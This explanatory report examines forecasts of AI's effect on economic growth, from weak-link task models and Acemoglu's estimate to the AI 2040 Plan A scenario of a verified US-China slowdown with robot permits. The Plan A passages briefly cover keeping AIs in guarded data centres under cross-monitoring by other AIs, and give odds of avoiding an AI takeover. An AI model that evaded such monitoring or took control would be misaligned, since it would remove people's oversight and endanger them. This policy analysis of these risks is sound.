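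Jones's main historical evidence is computers. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but as Jones remarks in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), its user is not 100 million times more productive. US growth has stayed near 2% a year as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet spread. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from falling, and that AI might do no more.

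### The most that free machines can add

The limit is easiest to calculate with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. Divide all tasks into two groups, A and B. Then

1 ÷ output = (A's share of spending ÷ quantity of A) + (B's share of spending ÷ quantity of B)

The shares are the starting shares of spending, and output and both quantities start at 1. Suppose A and B each take half of spending, and machines make A free and unlimited. The first term falls to zero and the second stays at 0.5, so output doubles and can't rise further. If A instead takes 95% of spending, the second term is 0.05, and output can rise at most twentyfold.

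This assumes that the people who used to do A don't move to B. Suppose instead that people do every task at the start, are equally good at all of them, and all move to B. When machines take over half the tasks, twice as many people work on each remaining task. The quantity of B doubles, the second term falls to 0.25, and output can rise fourfold. When machines take over 95% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 20 times as many people, and output can rise 400-fold instead of 20-fold.

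Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which lowers all of these ceilings.

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | 3.6 times | 72 times |

Jones and Tonetti apply the calculation to mental work, which they assume earns half of all pay, or a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5. For these figures, they assume that office workers don't move into manual work. If all of them could move and do it as well as the people already there, the gains would be about 48% and 100%. Few accountants could become electricians quickly, so the first pair of figures is a better guide to the first years and the second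 pair to later decades.

These are limits on the size of the economy, so their effect on growth depends on how long the change takes. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, which would still triple the usual rate.

Evidence on the elasticity between tasks is indirect. Economists have mostly measured how easily capital replaces labour, with estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because firms can also respond to high wages by giving a task to a machine. They point to the share of income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 predicts this fall, since computers became far cheaper and more widely used.

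### What automation has done since 1950

To find out how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades, a measurement they call "heroic".

By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 2% of the tasks that people still did, or slightly less since 2000. In software and computer manufacturing the rate was 3 to 4%. People did only about 19% of the tasks in 2023 but received 58% of the income, because scarce tasks command high prices. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited productivity in the tasks machines already do would raise output by only about 26%.

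A firm gains almost nothing at the moment it automates a task, because it switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. It gains later, because the machine keeps improving while people doing the same task barely do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. (Productivity growth here means growth that additional workers and machines don't explain.)

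The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss falls to 57%. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half".

### Two projections from one model

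Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which produces better machines that automate more tasks. In the first version, machines across the economy keep improving at the pace they have since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.

The second version assumes that all machines improve as fast as computers have, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Trammell and Korinek would class this rise to infinite income as a Type II growth explosion, although it takes about 40 years from the model's start in 2020.

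In both versions, long-run growth depends on the last few tasks, about which the historical data reveal little. If people always keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at half a percent a year. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Even the slow version then approaches growth of 19% a year, which doubles the economy about every four years, but it takes more than a century to get close. So their model doesn't rule out very fast growth, and they disagree with Binder mostly about when it comes.

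Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed from draft to draft. In January 2026 they used an elasticity of 0.5 and put the gain by 2060 at 19%. In a draft later than the March one used here, they used 0.2, and growth in the fast version reached 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. But the slow and fast versions of the March draft use the same elasticity and differ in how fast machines improve.

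### How Acemoglu gets 1% in ten years

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied two numbers:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average saving in cost on those tasks

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. Another study suggested that using AI would be profitable for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, early AI assistants cut labour costs by about 27%, which is about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Once firms invest a little more in response, GDP ends up about 1% higher.

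The result is low mainly because of the 4.6% figure. Acemoglu in effect assumes that AI in the 2030s will do little more than the systems of 2023 could, and that businesses will use it for fewer than one task in twenty. If AI instead helped with 40% of tasks at the same saving, the formula would give about 6%, and if it also halved the cost of those tasks, the formula would give 20%. The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. His figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the chatbots of 2023 would raise output, but a poor test of claims about AI that can do most jobs.

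Other economists using similar methods get larger numbers. Jones and Tonetti note that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over the decade, instead of less than 0.1 points a year.

### Scenarios between the extremes

The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 points a year to productivity growth in the coming decade. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper, examine how the federal budget would change if AI added more. In three of their four scenarios, AI adds another 0.5 points a year, which makes GDP about 5% larger after ten years and 16% larger after thirty. In the fourth, it adds 1 point and 6% fewer people work. They don't say how likely each scenario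 is, so the scenarios are tests for budget planning rather than forecasts.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, compares two scenarios from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and companies can copy the agents as needed. Across many runs of the model with different plausible inputs, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045.

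The median advantage was only 2.6 points. Over 20 years, that would multiply an economy's relative size by about 1.7, and a 3.8-point advantage would roughly double it, so a minority of runs with extreme growth must produce much of the 3.6. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of compute can run and on how much of its output the economy invests in compute. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition costs nothing, and he calls the result an upper bound on the benefits.

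| Source | What it assumes about AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Businesses use it for under 5% of tasks | About 1% more GDP after ten years |
| Dynan and colleagues, first three scenarios | It adds 0.5 points a year to productivity growth | About 5% more GDP after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow version | Machines improve as they have since 1950 | 13% more income per person by 2060 |
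| Sytsma | Agents can replace workers and researchers | Growth 3.8 points a year faster to 2045, on average |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | All machines improve as computers have | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI workers are cheap and can do most or all jobs | Growth above 30% a year |

The forecasts differ mainly in what they assume AI can do, so they disagree less about economics than the range suggests.

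### Three objections from 2023

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine arguments against explosive growth and found none decisive. The arguments about regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation were among the strongest, and the evidence on all three has changed since.

They accepted that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but thought that governments would have to coordinate worldwide and for a long time, because training AI keeps getting cheaper. Training costs have continued to fall. At Tadepalli's estimate of a 2.5-fold fall in the computation needed each year, training an equivalent model would take about a hundredth as much after five years, so a fixed limit on compute would soon stop constraining developers. Rules for factories also look like a weaker obstacle, since Binder found roughly annual doubling from plants that already comply with American rules. Public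 opposition could matter more. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned, and they say resistance could keep AI's economic effects small.

Erdil and Besiroglu complained that critics who cited land, energy or raw materials as bottlenecks rarely calculated how much growth these would still allow. Several such calculations now exist. Binder found that poorer ores would hardly slow the first few doublings, but that giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. The bottleneck objection has therefore become weaker for materials. It is stronger for human labour, for which Jones and Tonetti now have estimates, and remains unresolved for chips.

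The evidence is most mixed for the objection that automation is too slow. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth requires a great deal of automation in a short time, and automating 2% of the remaining tasks a year is far too slow for that. AI research seems to be getting automated much faster, if Anthropic's ratings of its own work are right. Physical work is not, since the number of industrial robots grew by only 9% in 2025.

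Erdil and Besiroglu were less convinced by the argument that people will always prefer some things to be made by people. That preference may still slow GDP growth, as in Trammell's example of the string quartet, even while factories keep doubling.

### If people keep one task in twenty

Binder replies to the weak-link argument that remaining human tasks would delay fast growth, not prevent it. Suppose people keep 5% of tasks, the elasticity is 0.5, and everyone moves into those tasks. Output can then rise 400-fold, but a ceiling that high hardly matters at first:

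1 ÷ output = (0.95 ÷ quantity of each automated task) + (0.05 ÷ 20)

Suppose people keep one task in twenty, the number of machines doubles in the first year, and the machines' owners keep reinvesting the same share of output. Output then reaches 200 times its starting level after about ten years, compared with just under eight if machines did everything. By then the human tasks have slowed growth to about 19% a year, and it keeps falling. Most of an industrial explosion could therefore still happen.

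The reply is less convincing at an elasticity of 0.3, where output stops growing at 72 times its starting level, or about six doublings. The reply also assumes an economy that has already automated 95% of its tasks, which is the point in dispute. If the share of tasks done by people fell by 2% a year, it would take about 66 years to go from 19%, its level in 2023, to 5%. At 4% a year, it would take 33 years.

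Bayesian Investor, a blog whose writer heard Jones speak in 2026, therefore focuses on the rate. The blogger thinks the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's slow version implies that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later, and the blogger thinks this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement.

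The early date depends on two claims. The first is that AI has learned in a more general way for about a decade, a change too recent to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023. This is fair, because an average since 1950 could not reveal such a recent change. The second is that the rapid progress METR has measured on software tasks will carry over to physical ones. The blogger offers no measurements to support this, and the failures with laundry and dishes in the simulated robot tests are evidence against it so far.

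### Machines that learn from the work they take over

Another reply concerns whether the last tasks get automated at all. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, June 2026), a theoretical paper by economists at MIT, treats data as a by-product of work. In their model, people doing a task produce data from which a machine can learn to do it. Better machines take over more tasks and produce more data. Farboodi and colleagues write that labour "trains its own replacement", much as the people in sensor suits do at the robot training centre in Liuzhou.

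If the stock of machines is fixed, automation starts fast and then slows down. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. For example, if the share is inversely proportional to time, each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but there are too few of them, and they earn more doing other tasks. This would look a lot like Jones and Tonetti's slow version.

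Farboodi and colleagues prove, however, that growth becomes explosive when the economy can invest in more machines, with output reaching infinity in finite time. This holds even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, extra data helps less and less, and machines wear out quickly. Data doesn't wear out, and it both improves machines at tasks they already do and lets them do new ones.

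"Finite time" could still mean many decades, because the proof is about the long run. Data from one industry may also be of little use in another. Farboodi and colleagues describe a case in which a core of data-rich industries automates quickly and uses most of its gains to improve itself, while the rest of the economy still relies on people. Such an economy might have excellent software and short-staffed care homes for a while, even if full automation came in the end.

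### What evidence would separate the two sides

For a long time, GDP won't help much in telling whether the economy is heading for explosive growth or stagnation. In the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model, the two paths look the same for 75 years.

The share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year would tell us more. If it rose from 2% to 10% and stayed there, the share of tasks done by humans would fall from 19% to 5% in about 13 years. Measuring it would require a more reliable method than asking ChatGPT. Physical tasks would also need to be counted separately, since mental work could be automated quickly while construction and care were not.

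The share of income spent on AI is another clue. If AI gets much cheaper and its share falls, as happened with computers after 2000, weak links are still limiting growth. If the share keeps rising while the price falls, machines are taking on new tasks fast enough to outweigh the lower price. A few years of a rising share wouldn't settle the question, because computers' share also rose in the late 1990s before it fell.

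Wages are harder to interpret, because weak links should raise pay in the jobs that machines can't do, but Farboodi and colleagues also expect wages to rise at first and stagnate only later. It would be more useful to know how well people who lose office jobs can do care, repair and construction work, because the ceiling is up to 20 times higher if they do it as well as existing workers.

Particular jobs may provide the clearest test of these two forecasts. Jones and Tonetti expect that, for at least several decades, people will still rewire renovated buildings, run kindergarten classes and look after confused dementia patients at night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that are necessary for economic growth.

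## Growth during a pause: AI 2040: Plan A

Output might still grow very fast if governments deliberately held AI back, as it does in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small American non-profit. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best people in every field) that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Thomas Larsen led *AI 2040* and wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the organisation, and four colleagues.

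AI 2040: Plan A describes its plan as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Its growth figures are forecasts of what would happen if governments adopted the proposed deal, which the paper describes as unlikely.

### The agreement between the US and China

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US proposes a joint slowdown, China accepts, and all new training of AI models stops |
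| 2030 | Training resumes under shared rules |
| 2032 | GDP grows by about 50% |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and its abilities stop rising |
| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful climb towards superintelligence |

Without the deal, AI would take over all AI research in 2030, and superintelligence would follow the same year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, argues that China might accept the deal because its leaders also fear upheaval at home and losing control of AI. Since they are behind in the race, an enforced tie would also suit them.

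The terms are written on the assumption that each government will try to cheat. Only a handful of factories can make advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company supplies the machines they need, so large stocks of new chips are hard to hide. In the first year, data-centre owners and chip makers declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Companies may keep running the AI models they already have. By the end of that year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a detailed summary by a Japanese consultant. Alexander puts the figure at 1.5%.

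Most of the world then joins. From 2030 the US and China raise a shared limit on AI ability. Companies publish almost all their AI research, so rivals and auditors can see how they train their models. Progress comes mainly from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

When the ceiling stops rising in 2035, people and AI systems spend five years working on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Until they solve it, operators keep the AIs in guarded data centres and have AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040 governments let the AIs they have come to trust make the final decisions on matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story, and that people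 should wait until 2100 if the trusted AIs advise it. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year it would take on the current course.

### Why output keeps growing when AI stops improving

Companies can still run more AIs when there is a limit on what each one can do. Hamamoto reports that AI and robots do about 20% of labour in 2032, weighted by its economic value, and about 85% in 2035. Suppose ordinary capital earns a third of income, and the human workforce and the level of technology stay fixed. In the standard production function, doubling the number of machines of every kind (equipment, chips and robots) in a year then multiplies output by 2^(machines' share of output).

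| Share of labour that AI and robots do | Machines' share of output | Growth when machines double in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 26% |
| 20% (the scenario's 2032) | 47% | 38% |
| 85% (the scenario's 2035) | 90% | 87% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column depends on what AI can do, and how fast machines multiply depends on factories. After 2035 the share stays roughly constant, and output can keep growing by 87% a year as long as the machines keep doubling. This calculation is simpler than the scenario's own economic model but gives nearly the same rate. Bayesian Investor reports that US output in the scenario grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, doubling about every 14 months.

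Compute in the scenario grows faster than output. Early in the agreement, a company with 2,800 H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip) holds 0.001% of the world's compute, so the world total is about 280 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion, more than 200 times as much, doubling about every eight months. An H100 does roughly a petaflop per second, so by Binder's very uncertain estimate of the human brain's computing power, 60 billion of them could run about seven AI workers for every person alive.

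At about $6,400 per H100-equivalent, the price implied at the start of the agreement, 60 billion of them would cost about $380 trillion, more than three times current annual world output. Buying that many would require much cheaper chips or a much larger economy, so growth in compute and growth in output depend on each other.

The early growth figure looks the least well supported. If AI and robots do only 20% of labour, 50% growth requires 2.4 times as many machines within one year, unless technology also improves. Chip makers might expand output that fast, but expanding power stations and factories at that rate would be much harder. Even in Binder's model, which starts from full automation, electricity output takes about four years to double the first time.

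The later rate is easier to defend. It matches the 1.2 years, or about 14 months, that Binder calculated for plants that run round the clock and reinvest everything. His figure rises to 2.2 years when some output is consumed, and the scenario includes large payments to citizens. But billions of expert-level AIs would have years to improve on the 2017 production methods he assumes, which could offset the slowdown from consumption.

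### Does 200-fold growth fit the yearly rates?

According to a footnote in the scenario, world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement drew attention to the footnote's wording, "200x orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 1 followed by 200 zeros. The footnote also gives a 200-fold rise in the average person's wealth, so it clearly means that GDP grows 200-fold.

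Growth of 50% in 2032 followed by seven years at 80% would multiply output by about 92. Seven years at 85% would multiply it by 111. If output also grew 10% in both 2030 and 2031, it would multiply by between 111 and 135 over the decade. That is well short of a 200-fold increase, which would require average growth of 70% a year for all ten years.

The two figures can still be reconciled, because the yearly rates are for the US and the footnote is about the world, where poorer countries might grow faster. An extra year at 80% would also bring the lower total to 200. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo describes an economy that roughly doubles every year. If output doubled in each of the seven years, the total from 2032 on would be 192. So the claim has the right order of magnitude but is probably too high for the US by less than a factor of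 two.

GDP growth of 80% also depends on what people buy. If output of some goods doubles in a year and output of the rest doesn't grow at all, the goods that double must make up 80% of spending. According to another of the scenario's footnotes, land becomes more expensive as manufactured goods get cheap. If people spent half their income on land and other things that factories can't make, the same factories would produce GDP growth of only 50%.

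Employment falls as output rises. Hamamoto gives an employment rate of 52% in 2033 and 17% in 2038, while Kokotajlo says 8% of Americans will be in paid work by the mid-2030s. The figures may differ because they count different groups of people. In either case, most people would not live on wages, and in the scenario they receive a dividend from the sale of compute and robot permits.

### Doubts about the growth forecast

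The AI Futures Project says it is uncertain about the model's numbers and confident only that AI will transform the economy. Windfall Trust's newsletter *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that critics question the model's assumptions about how much automated research yields and how quickly businesses adopt what it produces. Small differences in the yearly growth rate compound into large differences over seven years.

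| Forecast | Growth per year | Size after seven years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries today | 2% | 1.1 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 1.3–1.4 |
| Bayesian Investor's guess for Plan A | 30–60% | 6–27 |
| The scenario | 80–85% | 61–74 |
| Kokotajlo's rough description | 100% | 128 |

The second row comes from *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Moll and Imas (2026). They call growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" because they expect AI to affect GDP only after long delays. Their forecast assumes no pause, so a pause would presumably not raise it.

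Moll and Imas also believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way. Alexander argues that the Plan A deal can win wide support because AI will create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, including people who want faster growth. He concedes that none of this matters much if AI brings only a few useful inventions. But if Moll and Imas are right, AI could become dangerous well before it makes anyone much richer, and governments would have to agree to the slowdown without that surplus to share.

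### Stopping earlier

The scenario also describes four alternatives to Plan A. In one of them, Plan S, governments halt frontier AI progress for at least a few years, possibly indefinitely. The AI Futures Project ranks Plan S above sabotaging China's AI programme.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't forecast growth under Plan S in the comparison that Hamamoto summarises. A journalist in Semafor's *View* argues that even if development stopped, today's AI could drive years of growth once companies build enough data centres, but he doesn't estimate how much. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest numbers, from a model of the US economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work and GDP grows by 15% a year. None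 of the scenarios includes a halt, but the modest one is the best guide to what AI might add if it stopped improving.

An extra half a percentage point of growth a year makes the economy only a few percent larger after a decade, so by the AI Futures Project's forecast, stopping now would forgo nearly all of a more than hundredfold gain. The loss is much smaller under Moll and Imas's baseline, where ten years of growth at 2.5% instead of 4 to 5% leaves the economy 14 to 21% smaller. Some people would accept that loss in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

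### What a breakdown would leave behind

In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project calls Tom Davidson's criticism of Plan A constructive. Davidson objects that building up compute during a pause makes a later breakdown of the deal more dangerous. If the deal failed in 2034, each side would have far more chips than in 2029 and AI close to the level of top experts, and both could immediately switch their chips to AI research.

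The earlier model of the software loop gives a sense of the speed. With 200 times as many chips, a company could run 200 times as many AI researchers. If research sped up in proportion, a doubling of efficiency that took a year at the start of the agreement would take less than two days. The speed-up would be smaller than that, because researchers can't divide their work that finely and also need chips for experiments. A tenfold speed-up would still cut that year to about five weeks.

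Plan A makes this worse by favoring large training runs over better algorithms. That leaves many algorithmic improvements undiscovered, and a government that broke the agreement could use a vast workforce to look for them.

In the scenario, the US and China build their new data centres in countries where the other could easily attack them, so that neither could keep its chips if the deal collapsed. China builds in Canada, and the US builds in Mongolia. After a collapse, the US and Canada would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the Cold War doctrine that nuclear war would destroy both sides.

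As the economy grows, it relies more on AI and robots, which do most of the work by 2035. Destroying a country's data centres would then cripple it. This gives both governments a strong reason to keep the agreement, but it also gives each a reason to doubt that the other would carry out the threat to destroy its data centres. A government that doubted the threat might risk breaking the deal.

One advantage of building more chips instead of halting production is that any hidden chips become a smaller share of the world's compute. If a government hid 1.5% of the original 280 million chips, it would have about 4 million, which would be 0.007% of the world's compute by 2034. If all countries stopped making chips, the hidden chips would stay at 1.5% of the total and be much more valuable to whoever held them.

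### Whether countries would keep to restraint

Binder's doubt about restraint, that whoever reinvests more pulls ahead, also applies to this deal. Alexander gives the example of America growing at 150% a year and China at 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. Much smaller breaches would matter too. If one country grew at 90% and the other at 80%, the first would gain 46% on the second in seven years. At today's rates, a country growing at 3% while the other grew at 2% would gain 7% over the same period.

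Limiting AI ability alone would not prevent this, since a country could obey the limit and still build robot factories faster than its rival. In Alexander's account, the deal therefore also limits how many robots the countries build and confines AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor. Factories may be easier to spot than hidden chips, but inspectors would have to watch far more of the economy.

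Alexander also expects the agreement to weaken over time. The US and Russia kept nuclear arms treaties going for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. According to the AI Futures Project, he adds, a secret project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. He also says that training a dangerous AI will eventually take only a few scattered computers. For these reasons, Plan A aims to finish by 2040. Its eleven years are much longer than the Iran deal lasted and much shorter than the nuclear arms treaties did, though those treaties limited weapons that neither side used to run its economy.

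### Whether the US and China would sign

The most serious doubt about the terms is whether the US would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Plan A requires the president to agree to this. In Hamamoto's summary of Plan C, in which the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, talks with China fail because the US refuses. The AI Futures Project assumes that the president chooses wisely, and it tries to make only the responses of other countries realistic.

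A reader of the announcement argued that presidential candidates might not connect AI with China and might find it more popular to take over the AI companies. The reader thinks a government that believed in superintelligence would do that anyway. A Semafor journalist compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside greed and politics.

Séb Krier, another critic, objects that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for the trial and error that policy needs. The AI Futures Project replied that "the exact opposite is true". Alexander also describes the schedule as provisional and says the group would recommend moving faster or slower if the evidence changed. That partly answers Krier's objection, but the steps that have to come early, such as the shared inspections and the data centres abroad, would be hard to reverse.

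People who know the plan only from a summary may misjudge how slow it is. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi expects most of them to hear that AI should slow down and that this requires a deal with China, but also to grasp that change would still be very fast.

### The odds that its proponents give

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six writers, compared the plans, assuming the US attempts each one starting in early 2029. The table gives his median estimates of how each would turn out. The last column gives the range of odds that he and four co-writers put on each plan actually happening.

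| Plan | What the US does | Years from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 6 | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme to gain time | 2–3 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 10–20% |
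| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland made no such estimates for Plan S. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. By his numbers, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by nearly five points. So an unlikely plan could still be worth promoting, as long as this didn't make Plan B or an unstable deal more likely.

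The low odds for voluntary restraint match what Kokotajlo heard from an audience of about a hundred people, roughly 40 of whom worked at leading AI companies. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), he asked how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, so the company would slow down for one month.

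Qubit also reports that members of the team put the chance of misaligned AI causing human extinction at between 10% and 30%. Lifland's estimates for an AI takeover are higher, at 28% under Plan A and 75% under Plan D, since an AI could take control without killing everyone. Many scientists outside AI safety would dispute all of these figures, and there is no past event to check them against. The case for accepting slower growth depends much more on these estimates than on whether output would grow by 50% or 80% a year.

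## Robot permits in Plan A: a limit on growth that works like a tax

In *AI 2040*, output grows by more than 80% a year even though governments are slowing it. From 2032, the countries in the agreement limit how many robots and AI chips they make, and they sell the right to make them. Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this limit isn't one of the plan's core principles. But it affects growth more directly than the rest of the plan, because a ceiling on AI's abilities doesn't limit how many copies companies can run.

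### From monitored zones to a yearly payment

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by Bayesian Investor blogger Peter McCluskey, quotes the scenario's rules, under which countries allow AI-run industry only in special economic zones. Inspectors monitor factories there much as they monitor data centres. The zones make cheating easier to spot because an AI-run factory anywhere else is a breach, regardless of how many robots it has.

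The countries also set a worldwide limit on robot and compute production and negotiate each country's share. Each government auctions permits up to its share, and companies can resell them. Larsen and Romeo Dean, another of the scenario's writers, explain the scheme in Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast about AI and investment. Larsen calls it the "maximally libertarian" way to enforce a limit, because permits go to the highest bidders and officials don't choose which companies may build robots.

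The money goes to citizens. In the scenario, the American dividend is $45,000 in 2032, and Reserve's notes on the episode list later payments of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. Alaska already shares its oil revenue in a similar way. It paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to a bill from Senator Sanders's office.

### Fourfold growth or one doubling

Accounts of the plan give two different limits. The scenario text that McCluskey quotes caps production of robots and compute at "'only' 4x annual growth", or two doublings a year. Rodriguez and Cox say one doubling a year, as does Kokotajlo in the interview they summarise, though he is talking about growth in general. Larsen also says one doubling a year, for robots, but adds that the figure changes somewhat over time.

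Fourfold growth can't last through the 2030s. Suppose the US has 80 million robots in 2032, the scenario's cap for that year.

| Limit on growth | US robots in 2039 | Robots per American |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 10 billion | about 30 |
| Fourfold a year | 1.3 trillion | about 3,700 |

At 100 watts each, 1.3 trillion robots would use about seven times as much power as the world does now. Larsen describes trillions of robots as the kind of outcome the limit should prevent. The dividend also fits the slower rate. It grows from $45,000 to $10 million in eight years, so it doubles about once a year, as it would if the number of permits doubled each year and their price stayed the same.

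Most likely, then, the limit is fourfold in 2032, as stated in the scenario, and tightens to about one doubling per year later in the decade.

### What the 80 million robots are

The quoted text says that in 2032 "the US has a cap of 80M robots" and 5 billion H100-equivalents of compute. The 80M could be the number of robots in use or the number built that year. The second reading fits better, because the text describes a cap on production, and Dean also mentions a limit on how many robots and chips countries can produce.

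The difference is smaller than it sounds, because when the number of robots quadruples in a year, three quarters of those in use at the end of the year are new. If 80 million is the number in use, companies built 60 million of them in 2032 and needed a permit for each.

In the scenario, a permit costs about $200,000 per robot. The table multiplies that price by the number of permits and divides the revenue among roughly 350 million residents or 280 million adults. The AI Futures Project did not make these calculations, which are based on the quoted figures and leave out revenue from chip permits.

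| Meaning of 80 million | Permits sold in 2032 | Revenue | Per resident | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, after one doubling | 40 million | $8 trillion | $23,000 | $29,000 |
| Robots in use, after fourfold growth | 60 million | $12 trillion | $34,000 | $43,000 |
| Robots built that year | 80 million | $16 trillion | $46,000 | $57,000 |

So the $45,000 dividend matches 80 million permits if every resident gets a payment, and roughly matches 60 million if only adults do. If 60 million robot permits were sold, chip permits could also bring the payment to $45,000 per resident, at a price of $1,000 for each of 3.75 billion new H100-equivalents. The dividend is about the right size under either reading, so we can't use it to tell which one is intended.

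### A $200,000 charge on a $30,000 robot

For a company buying a robot, the permit works like a tax. Binder's example robot costs $30,000, so a $200,000 permit adds nearly seven times the machine's price. Instead of setting the amount as it would with a tax, the government sets the number of permits, and companies bid up the price until demand falls to that number.

Buyers would still pay for a permit if the robot earned enough. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock does about $263,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in six weeks without a permit and in ten and a half months with one, and few investments today pay back even that quickly.

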